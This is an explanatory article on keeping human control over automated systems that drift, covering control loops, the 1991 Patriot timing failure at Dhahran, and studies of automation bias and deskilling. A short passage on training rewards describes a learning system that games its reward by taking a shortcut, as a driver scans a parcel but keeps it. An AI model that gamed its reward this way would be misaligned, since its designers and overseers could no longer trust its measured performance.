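# Keeping human control over automated systems that drift from their design intent

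## Control, drift and the four places a correction can act

A thermostat is one of the simplest automated control systems. It repeatedly measures a room's temperature, compares the reading with a setting, such as 20 degrees, and switches the heating on or off to close the gap. No part of it checks whether 20 degrees is the right setting. People have to choose the setting and notice when it is no longer right, perhaps because the spare room has become a nursery or the price of gas has doubled.

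The *design intent* of a larger automated system, such as a missile battery, a hospital risk score or a fleet of driverless taxis, is what its designers want it to do and the conditions in which they expect it to work. In use, the system's behaviour can move away from that intent. This *drift* may start in the software, the surroundings, the system's training or the people who supervise it. The *operator*, the person or organisation that runs the system and can intervene in it, likewise has to notice the gap and decide what to correct.

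### The loop and the loop above it

Engineers call the thermostat's cycle a *control loop*, a repeated sequence of sensing, deciding and acting meant to keep a process near a goal. The repetition matters because the surroundings keep changing, and because each new reading also reflects the effect of the last action.

To decide what to do, a controller needs both a reading and a model of how the process will respond, called the *process model*. A thermostat's model is simple (heating on, room warms; heating off, room cools). A power station operator's is far richer but serves the same purpose. In 1970 Conant and Ashby, two researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, proved that, under stated assumptions, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must match the structure of the thing it regulates. When the model is wrong,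 the control loop can run smoothly and still miss its goal. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson later included this kind of mismatch in her model of accidents. A thermostat whose sensor reads two degrees too high will hold the room at 18 degrees and display 20. Detecting the error takes a second thermometer, because the display shows the faulty sensor's reading.

Chris Argyris, who studied how organisations learn, used a thermostat to distinguish two ways of dealing with an error. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (1982), he described a thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, which corrects every departure from 68 without changing the setting. He called this *single-loop learning*. *Double-loop learning* would be like a thermostat that could question its setting. In 1978, he and Donald Schön had described this in organisations as correcting an error by changing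 the norms, policies and objectives behind it, and the assumptions that go with them.

Argyris thought that organisations do the first almost all the time, and that they design their quality controls, and the audits of those controls, only for that. His example was a large newspaper whose senior managers treated work as a contest with one another. They insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would calm things down. A year after they got both, some errors had gone, but the harder ones had moved inside the new system, where they were more difficult to see and discuss.

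That is one consultant's account of one client, and the wider evidence is thinner than the idea's fame suggests. Smith's profile *Chris Argyris* (2013) notes that Argyris and his associates did the great majority of the research on the models. A *Guest editorial* on the field lists 20 schemes of "levels of learning" since 1963 and finds plenty of concepts but little measurement. The distinction is useful for describing corrections, but the evidence doesn't establish that the deeper correction works better.

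Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) describes a much earlier machine with a second loop, the homeostat. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet. Each unit sends the other three a current that grows with its magnet's distance from the centre, so each magnet pushes on all the others. With suitable settings, the magnets settle in the centre and return there after a push. With unsuitable ones, they swing away faster and faster. The second loop is a stepping switch on each unit. When the magnet has swung about 45 degrees, the switch moves to a new setting, taken from a table of random numbers, and keeps changing settings until the magnet comes back. Four switches with 25 positions each give 390,625 combinations. In one test of a single unit, the operator reversed a connection and the magnet swung away, but the first new setting happened to steady it. When the operator reversed the connection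 again, three settings failed before the fourth worked.

Ashby compared this with an aircraft's automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects the ailerons (the flaps that roll the plane) backwards, an ordinary autopilot responds to a small roll by making it bigger, until the plane crashes. A homeostat would also increase the roll at first, but once the roll passed the limit, it would try other settings until one levelled the plane. Ashby called such systems ultrastable. In his general definition, as given in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System*, an ultrastable system has an ordinary feedback with its environment and a second feedback that works intermittently and much more slowly. The second changes how the system reacts only when certain variables leave their limits. Di Paolo's (2006) lecture notes on Ashby explain that organisms need both because they meet frequent small disturbances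 and occasional lasting changes in their conditions. For a thermostat, an open window is a small disturbance, while a new extension on the house is a lasting change that may require different settings.

But the homeostat's second loop does less than Argyris had in mind. The machine could find new ways to meet its goal, but it could not change the goal, because nothing in it could move the 45-degree limit. It could also come to depend on a condition it had adapted to. Ashby's operator tied two of the magnets together with a light glass fibre, which upset the balance, and the machine found settings that were stable with the fibre in place. When the operator removed the fibre, the system became unstable.

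Only someone outside the machine can change its goal. Dubberly Design Office's *Systems Theory in Design* (2020) draws this as a second loop above the thermostat's, in which a user watches the same temperature and sets the goal.

### What it takes to be in control

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize writers on loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) for often failing to define control. They define it broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals can't be outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, and success can't be due to luck, as in winning a fair lottery. By this definition, the thermostat controls nothing because it sets no goals of its own, but its owner has control as long as the thermostat works.

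The definition comes with four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and reset them when circumstances change. A tourist who finds the road to the airport closed but refuses to leave the planned route misses the flight and loses the holiday, though a detour or a later flight would have saved it. There must also be a working control loop. A driver who has left his glasses at home can see a lorry but not a child running into the road. Good judgment and good brakes don't help him, because the loop has failed at sensing.

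The next requirement is *requisite variety*, Ashby's term for having enough possible responses to meet the disturbances that arise. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may lack the power for a blizzard. Only the responses the system will actually use count, so a heater strong enough for the blizzard also fails if someone has capped its output to save fuel. Finally, the goals of the parts must align with the goals of the whole. If a chef's assistant salts the food during preparation and the chef, not knowing this, salts it again, the meal is ruined even though both did their jobs.

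Control in this sense always belongs to someone at a particular level. A delivery driver who steals his lorry and its load is in control of them, but his employer is not. The requirements also overlap, as Chin and colleagues accept, and this affects the choice of remedy. They discuss the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed on a cold morning. One can attribute this to a lack of variety, since the seal could not cope with the cold, and then the remedy is a better seal. One can also attribute it to misaligned goals, since the push to launch often worked against the aim of launching safely, and then a better seal would not fix the problem.

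*Human oversight* commonly means people monitoring an automated system and intervening when it errs. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that regulations and standards conflate control with oversight. They use *control* for operational measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. They use *oversight* for work done after the event, or at the level of policy and management, that detects failures, repairs them, or gives people a reason to prevent the next one. For example, a switch that cuts off an overheating boiler is control, while reading the monthly gas bill is oversight, since the bill may show that the heating ran all through August, but only after the gas has been used.

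Oversight can therefore prevent a failure only if there is some control for it to work through. An alarm prevents nothing unless the person who hears it can stop the machine in time. The distinction between oversight and control depends partly on where one draws the edge of the system. An inspector who rejects faulty goods at the end of a production line can be described as overseeing the line, or as part of the controls of a larger system that includes the inspector. Manheim and Homewood accept either description as long as the firm says clearly which it means and what the supervision is for, but they always require the ability to detect a failure. A person whose job is to approve whatever the computer proposes, in a process that leaves no room for independent judgment, adds very little.

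### Where drift comes from

Drift is a new or growing gap between a system's behaviour in use and its design intent, whatever the cause. This is broader than the "goal drift" that Chin and colleagues describe, in which goals that were initially aligned with each other diverge over time. Because design intent includes the conditions the designers expected, a system can drift without any change to its code.

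Sometimes small faults accumulate. A temperature sensor that gains a hundredth of a degree a week does no harm in its first month, but after four years it is off by two degrees. Software changes can suddenly move a system away from its design intent, as when an update that improves the display also wipes the weekend schedule.

The surroundings can also change, or the way people use the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety arrangements assume that someone on board can take over in heavy rain. If a family starts using the car to transport children on their own, the arrangement no longer works, even though the car itself hasn't changed. Similarly, a car that responds to trouble by pulling over and waiting relies on someone being there to notice, and nobody is there once an operator switches it to parcel deliveries.

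Training rewards are a less obvious source of drift. Many systems learn their behaviour from a score that only stands in for what the designers want. Chin and colleagues give a human example, in which a company pays drivers a bonus for delivering every parcel but counts a delivery whenever a driver scans the barcode at the right address. A driver can scan the code, keep the parcel and still earn the bonus. A machine that learns a similar shortcut has drifted from its design intent, even though it is doing what its training rewarded.

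Human supervision can drift too. Manheim and Homewood list alert fatigue, boredom and the loss of unused skills among the ways human control fails. Experimenters have also measured *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or its silence, without checking other evidence. If the design relied on an attentive person at the screen, the arrangement has drifted from that design once the person stops looking.

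Several of these can occur together, and some systems distort the evidence that would expose them. Manheim and Homewood mention predictive policing, in which software suggests where to send patrols. Officers record more crime in the districts they patrol, and those records go back into the software, so a mistaken prediction comes to look accurate.

### Four ways to correct it

Suppose an office building has a heating controller that learns. Its designers meant it to have the desks at 20 degrees when the staff arrive, using as little fuel as possible. It estimates from past mornings how long the building needs to warm up and starts the boiler accordingly. In its second winter, staff begin to find their desks cold when they arrive.

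The caretaker can come in early and start the boiler by hand. This is an *output fix*, a correction that blocks, overrides, filters or restarts but leaves the source of the behaviour in place. It works the same day, even if nobody knows the cause. But the desks will be cold again on any morning the caretaker doesn't start the boiler early.

An engineer can instead refit the warm-up estimate to this winter's readings. This is a *model update*, which recalibrates or retrains a system on new data while keeping its goal the same. If the building now warms more slowly because the landlord has put in smaller radiators, a model update is enough to fix the problem.

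But the estimate may have been right, and the boiler may start late because the installer gave so much weight to saving fuel that a cold first hour scores better than an early start. New data will not fix this, because the controller will still favour the late start even with a more accurate estimate. Someone has to reduce the weight on saving fuel or add a rule that warmth at the start of the day comes first. Either correction is a *goal change*, which is a correction to what the system is built or rewarded to achieve, including the priority of its rules.

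Or perhaps the designers assumed that a sensor in the corridor would reflect the temperature at the desks, and the firm has since put up a partition between them. Moving the sensor is an *assumption change*, a correction to what the designers assumed about the environment, the users or the supervisors. It is easy to confuse with a model update because both give the system a more accurate model of the building. But a model update changes only the values in the model, not its structure, so more readings from the corridor would never show that the desks are cold.

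In Argyris's terms, fixing an output or updating the model is single-loop learning, while changing a goal or an assumption is double-loop learning. Ashby's stepping switches are closest to an automatic model update, since they change the machine's settings but not its limits.

A fix that leaves the cause of drift alone may let the drift return, possibly in a form that is harder to see, as at Argyris's newspaper. But a deeper correction is not always better. Harm that is happening now may need to be stopped before anyone can diagnose the cause, and the diagnosis may be wrong or, as with Challenger, open to more than one reading. Goals can also change for the worse. Chin and colleagues give the example of researchers who slide from wanting to publish good work to wanting to publish a lot of it. Some disturbances also need only a routine adjustment. When somebody opens a window, the operator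 can keep the building warm by turning up the heating, without rethinking its purpose.

Anyone who runs such a system has to work out how to detect drift when the system's own readings may also be wrong. Once they detect it, they have to decide whether to correct the system's output or the goals and assumptions behind its controls.

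## The Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, 1991

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles to shoot down aircraft and other missiles. Each battery has a radar, a control station with a computer, and eight launchers. On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, a Patriot battery guarding the air base at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud, a Soviet-designed ballistic missile that Iraq had modified to fly further. The Scud hit a warehouse that the Army was using as a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Thirteen of them came from the 14th Quartermaster Detachment, a reserve unit that purified water (Kozaryn, 2001, *Scud Alert*).

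The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), Patriot's designers intended it for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. They expected a battery to move around to avoid detection and to run for only a few hours in any one place. In Saudi Arabia, the Army generally kept its batteries in fixed positions and used them against missiles that flew more than twice as fast. Alpha Battery, at the air base, had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived.

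### From a tenth of a second to 687 metres

The Patriot radar first searches a wide area. When it detects something that could be a Scud, the computer uses a Scud's speed and the time since the last detection to predict where a Scud would be on the radar's next scan. It then processes only the radar signals from a small region around that point, called the *range gate*. If the object is inside the gate, the computer confirms it as a Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer discards the signals that would have shown the missile.

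The clock behind this prediction counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To get seconds, the computer multiplied the count by 0.1, as the computer scientist Skeel (1992) explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*. In binary, 0.1 never ends, just as a third never ends in decimal. It runs 0.000110011001100..., with the group 0011 repeating forever. The computer's registers, the small stores in which it did its arithmetic, held only 24 bits. That left 23 places after the point, and the software dropped the rest:

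0.00011001100110011001100 in binary ≈ 0.0999999046 in decimal

The stored number is too small by about 0.000000095, or roughly one part in a million (exactly one part in 2<sup>20</sup>). Every tick of the clock adds that much error. In 100 hours there are 360,000 seconds, or 3,600,000 ticks, so the total is

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

GAO worked out the effect on the range gate for different running times:

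| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Dividing 687 metres by 0.3433 seconds gives a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second. The text of the GAO report puts the Scud's speed at about 3,750 miles per hour, which is only 1,676 metres per second. That speed would move the gate by about 575 metres, so the gate was hundreds of metres off in either case. The likeliest explanation for the difference is that a Scud slows down as it falls through the air. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) gives the modified Scud a speed of 2,300 metres per second on re-entering the atmosphere and about 2,000 at a height of 10 to 12 kilometres, where Patriots typically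 met it. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) gives 2,000 to 2,200 at that height. GAO's table therefore seems to use the speed at interception, and the figure in its text is probably a rough general one.

Rounding the last binary place, instead of cutting the number short, would have delayed the failure from about 20 hours to about 80. *Floating-Point Arithmetic & the Patriot Missile Failure* (2023) shows in a worked exercise that rounding would have made the error four times smaller, or 0.086 seconds after 100 hours. At 2,000 metres per second, that is still about 170 metres, more than the 137 metres at which GAO estimated that a battery would lose its target.

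### Why the error did not cancel

Skeel saw a problem with this explanation. Tracking a missile depends on the time between two radar pulses, and a slightly slow clock doesn't affect that interval if it is equally slow for both.

Suppose one pulse comes 100 hours after the battery starts up and the next comes a second later. The true times are 360,000 and 360,001 seconds. The faulty conversion turns them into about 359,999.6567 and 360,000.6567. Each is a third of a second too low, but the difference between them is still one second, to within a millionth. A Scud travels about two millimetres in a millionth of a second, so the gate should have stayed on the target.

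The reason it didn't, according to Skeel, was an earlier improvement. Programmers had written the original software 20 years before in assembly language, which spells out a computer's individual instructions. When the Army sent Patriot to the Gulf, it modified this software several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles. One change introduced a subroutine, a reusable piece of code, that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not put it in all of them. The computer could then subtract an inaccurate time from an accurate one:

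360,001 − 359,999.6567 = 1.3433 seconds

One second had passed, but the computer calculated with 1.3433, and so it placed the gate 687 metres too far along the Scud's path.

On Skeel's account, either the old or the new conversion would have been harmless if the programmers had used it everywhere. He attributes the finding to "further inquiries" and does not name his sources. GAO's staff examined the relevant programs but do not mention the missing calls to the subroutine. Still, Skeel's version is more complete, because the error that GAO describes should have cancelled out if nothing else was wrong.

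### A warning without a number

The Army had few ways to find the fault before it did harm. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders chose not to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them. On 11 February, two weeks before the strike, the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software, received Israeli data. It showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after 8 hours of continuous running.

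Officials there later told GAO that Patriot will not track a Scud once the shift reaches 50 percent. Because the shift grows in proportion to time, the Israeli figure is enough to work out when that happens:

8 hours × 50/20 = 20 hours

GAO did this calculation after the war, but the project office did not do it in February. Its officials confirmed that running the system for long periods reduced accuracy, and they included a correction in a software version released on 16 February. But they thought the Israeli case was unusual because they assumed that other users weren't running their systems for 8 hours or more at a time. According to an Army report quoted in The Seattle Times article *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), the program office had attached no significance to the change because "no prior related tracking problems had been seen".

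In a message to Patriot users on 21 February, the project office warned that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and offset the target, and said that a software change was on its way. It did not say how many hours counted as very long. Army officials told GAO they had not thought more detailed guidance was necessary, again because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose targets.

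The Seattle Times reported, based on internal Army documents, that technicians sent operators no alert. GAO's account, in which a message was sent, is probably more reliable because it is later, more specific and based partly on interviews with the project office. The difference mattered little to the crew, because a soldier who read the message could not tell whether 8, 20 or 100 hours counted as very long, and would not have learned when to restart the computer.

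Alpha Battery had been running for at least 100 hours at the time of the strike, so it started no later than the afternoon of 21 February, the same day as the message. By GAO's reckoning, the battery could no longer track a Scud from around midday on the 22nd. Iraq fired two Scuds at Dhahran early the next morning, but they were a poor test of the battery's tracking. The US Department of Defense, in *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm*, records that one was on a course that threatened nothing and the other broke up in flight.

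According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a group that campaigns for missile defence, the corrected software left the United States on 23 February, reached Riyadh on the 24th and got to Dhahran on the 26th, a day after the strike. Army officials blamed the delay on the time it took to arrange air and ground transport during the war.

### What the crew could see

The Scud struck at 8:32 p.m. Two Patriot batteries were in range, but one was out of operation. Major Larry Hollars, the battalion's commander, watched on a monitor in an underground bunker as the missile came within about 20 miles of the air base. According to The Seattle Times, he could see that Alpha Battery's radar was not tracking it.

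Orr's (1991) *Patriot info*, an internet post summarising an *Aviation Week* article, relays a retired Army officer's statement that Alpha's crew received warnings by voice and data link but could not engage the Scud because no target appeared on the display. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance gives a slightly different account, in which a battery detected the Scud but could not confirm what it was. That would fit a misplaced range gate, since the system uses the gate to confirm a target but not in the initial wide search.

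The crew had the authority to decide when to fire, but this did not help against a missile the computer failed to display. In the first days of the war, Patriot computers had automatically launched more than 20 missiles at false targets caused by stray signals from American aircraft and other equipment. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* describes how units then switched to manual firing. This let operators hold fire on false targets, but they could not tell from an empty screen whether the sky was clear or the gate was in the wrong place.

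The soldiers could have known how long their computer had been on, but they had no reason to think it mattered. Sullivan and colleagues, who reviewed Patriot's record for the American Physical Society, concluded that the operators were not to blame for its shortcomings in the war.

### Restart, time limit or patch

Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Doing this every 8 hours would have kept the gate within 55 metres of its correct position. It was only an output fix, because the faulty arithmetic stayed in the software and the error began to grow again at once. Restarting also left the battery unable to detect missiles for about a minute. That was a real risk on a night when the neighbouring battery was out of action, but a tiny one compared with more than three days with the gate in the wrong place. Crews elsewhere usually shut their computers down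 briefly after several hours anyway. This would have kept the error small even if nobody knew about it, and may be one reason the Army had seen no tracking problems before.

A stated limit on running time would have made the restart dependable. The project office had the data to set one on 11 February and could have included it in the 21 February message. An instruction such as "Restart at least every 8 hours" can be sent without flying anything to the crews. But it works only if every crew receives it and keeps following it, and if the people who set the limit leave a margin for faster missiles.

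The patch compensated for the timing error, so crews no longer had to remember to restart the system. In the terms used earlier, it comes closest to a model update, because it corrected the computer's estimate of where the target would be without changing its goal. But a crew had to shut its battery down for one to two hours to install a new version, and this one reached Dhahran ten days after its release. Restarts could have kept the timing error small during those ten days.

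GAO checked the patch by redoing the key calculations for longer running times. After the war, the Army also ran an endurance test to see whether long running times caused other problems. The test addressed the mistaken assumption about how long people ran the system, which had persisted even after the Israeli data and the first correction.

### Whether a working clock would have saved the barracks

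The Army's investigators called the software fault the most likely explanation but said nobody would ever know the exact cause for certain. Officials had first suggested that the Scud was tumbling or breaking up, and the retired officer in Orr's summary thought it was flying faster than the software allowed for. There were no recordings to settle the matter, but a 687-metre error is enough to explain the failure on its own.

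Even if Alpha Battery had tracked the Scud, it would only have had a chance to fire at it, and Patriots may have destroyed very few Scuds in that war. The Army lowered its reported success rate from 96 percent in March 1991 to 69 percent in May and 59 percent in April 1992. Hildreth's *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (1992) found that the Army did not have enough data to be highly confident in its claims. Later that year, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reported strong evidence of a destroyed or disabled warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements.

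Lewis and Postol studied news footage of 33 attempts to intercept Scuds and found no unambiguous case of a destroyed warhead. Critics objected that a Scud moves about 70 metres between two frames of ordinary video, so the footage could not show how close a Patriot had come. But many of the misses were several times larger than 70 metres. Sullivan and five colleagues examined the method and judged it sound, although one of the six had reservations about whether the bright object in the pictures was the warhead.

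The battery's own record of kills was also unreliable. Patriot's chief engineer told GAO that the missile's fuse could sense a target and detonate at up to six times the distance needed to destroy it, and that the system would still record a kill.

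## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Nothing on the Patriot crew's screens at Dhahran could have shown them the fault. Many other systems do display evidence of a fault, and rely on somebody to notice it and step in. Since the 1940s, psychologists have tested how well people do this.

The best-known reasons for doubt come from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that automation can add to the problems with human operators instead of removing them. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, and leave people "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". In practice, those tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

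Bainbridge thought people would be bad at both monitoring an automated system and taking over when it fails. They cannot keep watching something that hardly ever goes wrong, and they lose the skills they need to take over because the machine does the work. A failing process also needs unusual actions, so the operator has to be more skilled than average just when he is out of practice. She drew on some earlier studies, but most of this was argument, and each part of it can be tested.

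### Watching for faults

Bainbridge based her claim about watching on the work of the British psychologist Norman Mackworth. His participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in equal steps and had to report an occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than half an hour when very little happens, and that an automatic alarm has to monitor for problems instead. She then asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

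Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" called monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible". That is too strong, because a person whose detection rate falls still catches some faults. But Mackworth's participants only had to watch a clock, while most supervisors of automation have other work as well.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested people who were busy with other tasks. An earlier report on this work, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describes the method in detail. Twenty-four adults used a computer flight simulation, steering with a joystick and managing the fuel by hand while the computer monitored four meters. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, one of the pointers moved away from its normal position. The computer usually detected and corrected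 this. When it failed to, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

For one group the computer's reliability stayed constant, at 14 of the 16 faults caught for half of these people and 9 of the 16 for the others. For a second group the computer alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. The second group was soon catching more than 80 percent of the faults the computer missed, while the first group's detection rate stayed low. When the experimenters turned off the automatic monitoring for the final 20 minutes, the first group improved but did not catch up with the second.

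It made no difference whether the constant rate was high or low. People with seven faults to find in ten minutes did no better than people with two, so the rarity of faults does not explain this, at least within this range. The researchers attributed the result to what they called complacency, in which people soon settle on a view of a device that always behaves the same way and stop checking it.

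That word is a little unfair to the participants. The experimenters had told them to focus on steering and fuel, although they also had to supervise the computer. Giving less attention to a task that a machine mostly handles is not obviously a mistake. And when Parasuraman and colleagues gave participants only the monitoring task, the participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the computer was. This result probably differs from Mackworth's because the sessions were too short and the faults too frequent for boredom to set in. Having either too little or too much to do can make a supervisor miss faults.

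### Following the computer's advice

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the computer did not flag it. In a *commission error*, a person follows the computer's recommendation even though other evidence shows that it is wrong.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both in an experiment with 80 students. Each completed eight short simulated flights, steering with a joystick, pressing a button at marked points on a map and responding whenever a gauge went into the red. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

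Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though they had the correct information in front of them. One student followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. So warning people that a system makes mistakes may not be enough, because these students knew the aid made mistakes and followed it anyway.

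The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for students without it. They made about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 where the aid was wrong. The same aid would have done more harm than good if it had been wrong often enough, or if its errors had done enough harm to outweigh the benefit on ordinary events.

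In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report that professional pilots used to highly computerised cockpits also made both kinds of error on simulated airline-type flights. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum article on human control of AI, gives an error rate of around 55 percent for the classic simulator studies, in situations where the pilots could have checked.

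Mosier and colleagues found that making the pilots answerable for their performance had no clear effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. The pilots also tended to remember seeing expected cues that were not there. Investigators therefore have reason to be wary of an operator's recollection, even an honest one, that the instruments confirmed the computer's output.

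### Taking over

An operator who notices the fault may still struggle to correct it because, according to Bainbridge, manual skill fades without practice. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. An expert who has only been watching may have become a beginner again, and then can't easily tell whether an odd reading means that the plant is faulty or that he misjudged his last action.

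The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators who control a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant is doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over doesn't have that time.

Psychologists call this knowledge of the current state *situation awareness*. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and then made the program fail. People who had less situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. How much awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working things out to passively receiving answers.

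The skill itself seems to survive short breaks. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do a task by hand for ten minutes, leave it to the computer for ten minutes and then resume doing it by hand. They found no lasting drop in performance. This is consistent with Bainbridge, who was concerned with people who stop practising for much longer. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) describes a study of pilots in which heavy reliance on automation was associated with a loss of the critical thinking they need in unexpected situations.

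### The colonoscopy study

Evidence that using AI at work erodes people's skills is recent. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

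Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and, for a trial, used it on some days but not others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations with the new system in place. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

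Before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the drop could be small or very serious. It remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. According to Rogelberg (2025) in Fortune, Romańczyk had not expected this result and suspected that the doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

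The study cannot rule out other causes. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed, especially as the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 percent of the patients in the main comparison.

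The doctors may also have been more rushed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, pointed out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends looking while drawing the camera back out. A doctor who rushes this will probably find fewer adenomas. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations in the second period, which is also below the original 28.4 percent, though this difference could be chance. A change in the patients or the pace of work could explain this lower rate, but so could a real loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

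Even if the software did cause the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that a general change over time is an unlikely explanation, because the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in a few months. That is also a reason to doubt that AI eroded their skills in the same period. The researchers suspect that doctors who were used to AI became less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected computer help. If they are right, the drop is a case of complacency, like the one in the flight simulator, and may be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

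A longer study found no decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, describes work by Okumura and colleagues, who followed doctors at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25 percent got better, even in examinations without AI. The others stayed about the same. The team included developers of the AI system, which is a reason for some caution.

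Budzyń and colleagues studied only experienced doctors, although according to the editorial the Polish decline was worst among less experienced ones. The largest drops were at the two centres with the highest initial detection rates, whereas the strong detectors in Okumura's study improved. The Polish pattern may partly be regression to the mean, since a centre that has an unusually good three months will tend to look worse in the next three.

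One short study found a drop and one longer study found none, so it is too early to say that AI makes these doctors worse. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in a random order. The answer also affects how to interpret earlier trials of the software. In Poland, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4 to 25.3 percent, but only compared with doctors working without it who had already been exposed to it. Zhou thinks one would have to examine the design of each earlier trial before concluding that the same thing happened in it.

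### Checking AI output one item at a time

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had four groups of three specialists in psychology or computer science check an AI system's grading of student tests. Each had 20 minutes for 82 graded answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. The researchers were studying how to design the checkers' screens and held discussions about the work, so the study shows how the checkers felt but not how many errors they caught.

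Arithmetic also makes checking everything unrewarding, as an example with invented figures shows. An AI system produces 100,000 outputs, and 1 in 1,000 is faulty. A checker catches 70 percent of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 2 percent of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Good | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,068 | 97,932 | 100,000 |

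Of the 2,068 flags, only 70 are real:

70 / 2,068 ≈ 3.4 percent

A checker who handles 500 outputs a day would raise about ten false flags a day and one correct flag about every three days. Whoever receives the flags will be tempted to stop taking them seriously. The checker may also become more reluctant to flag anything, which will let more faults through.

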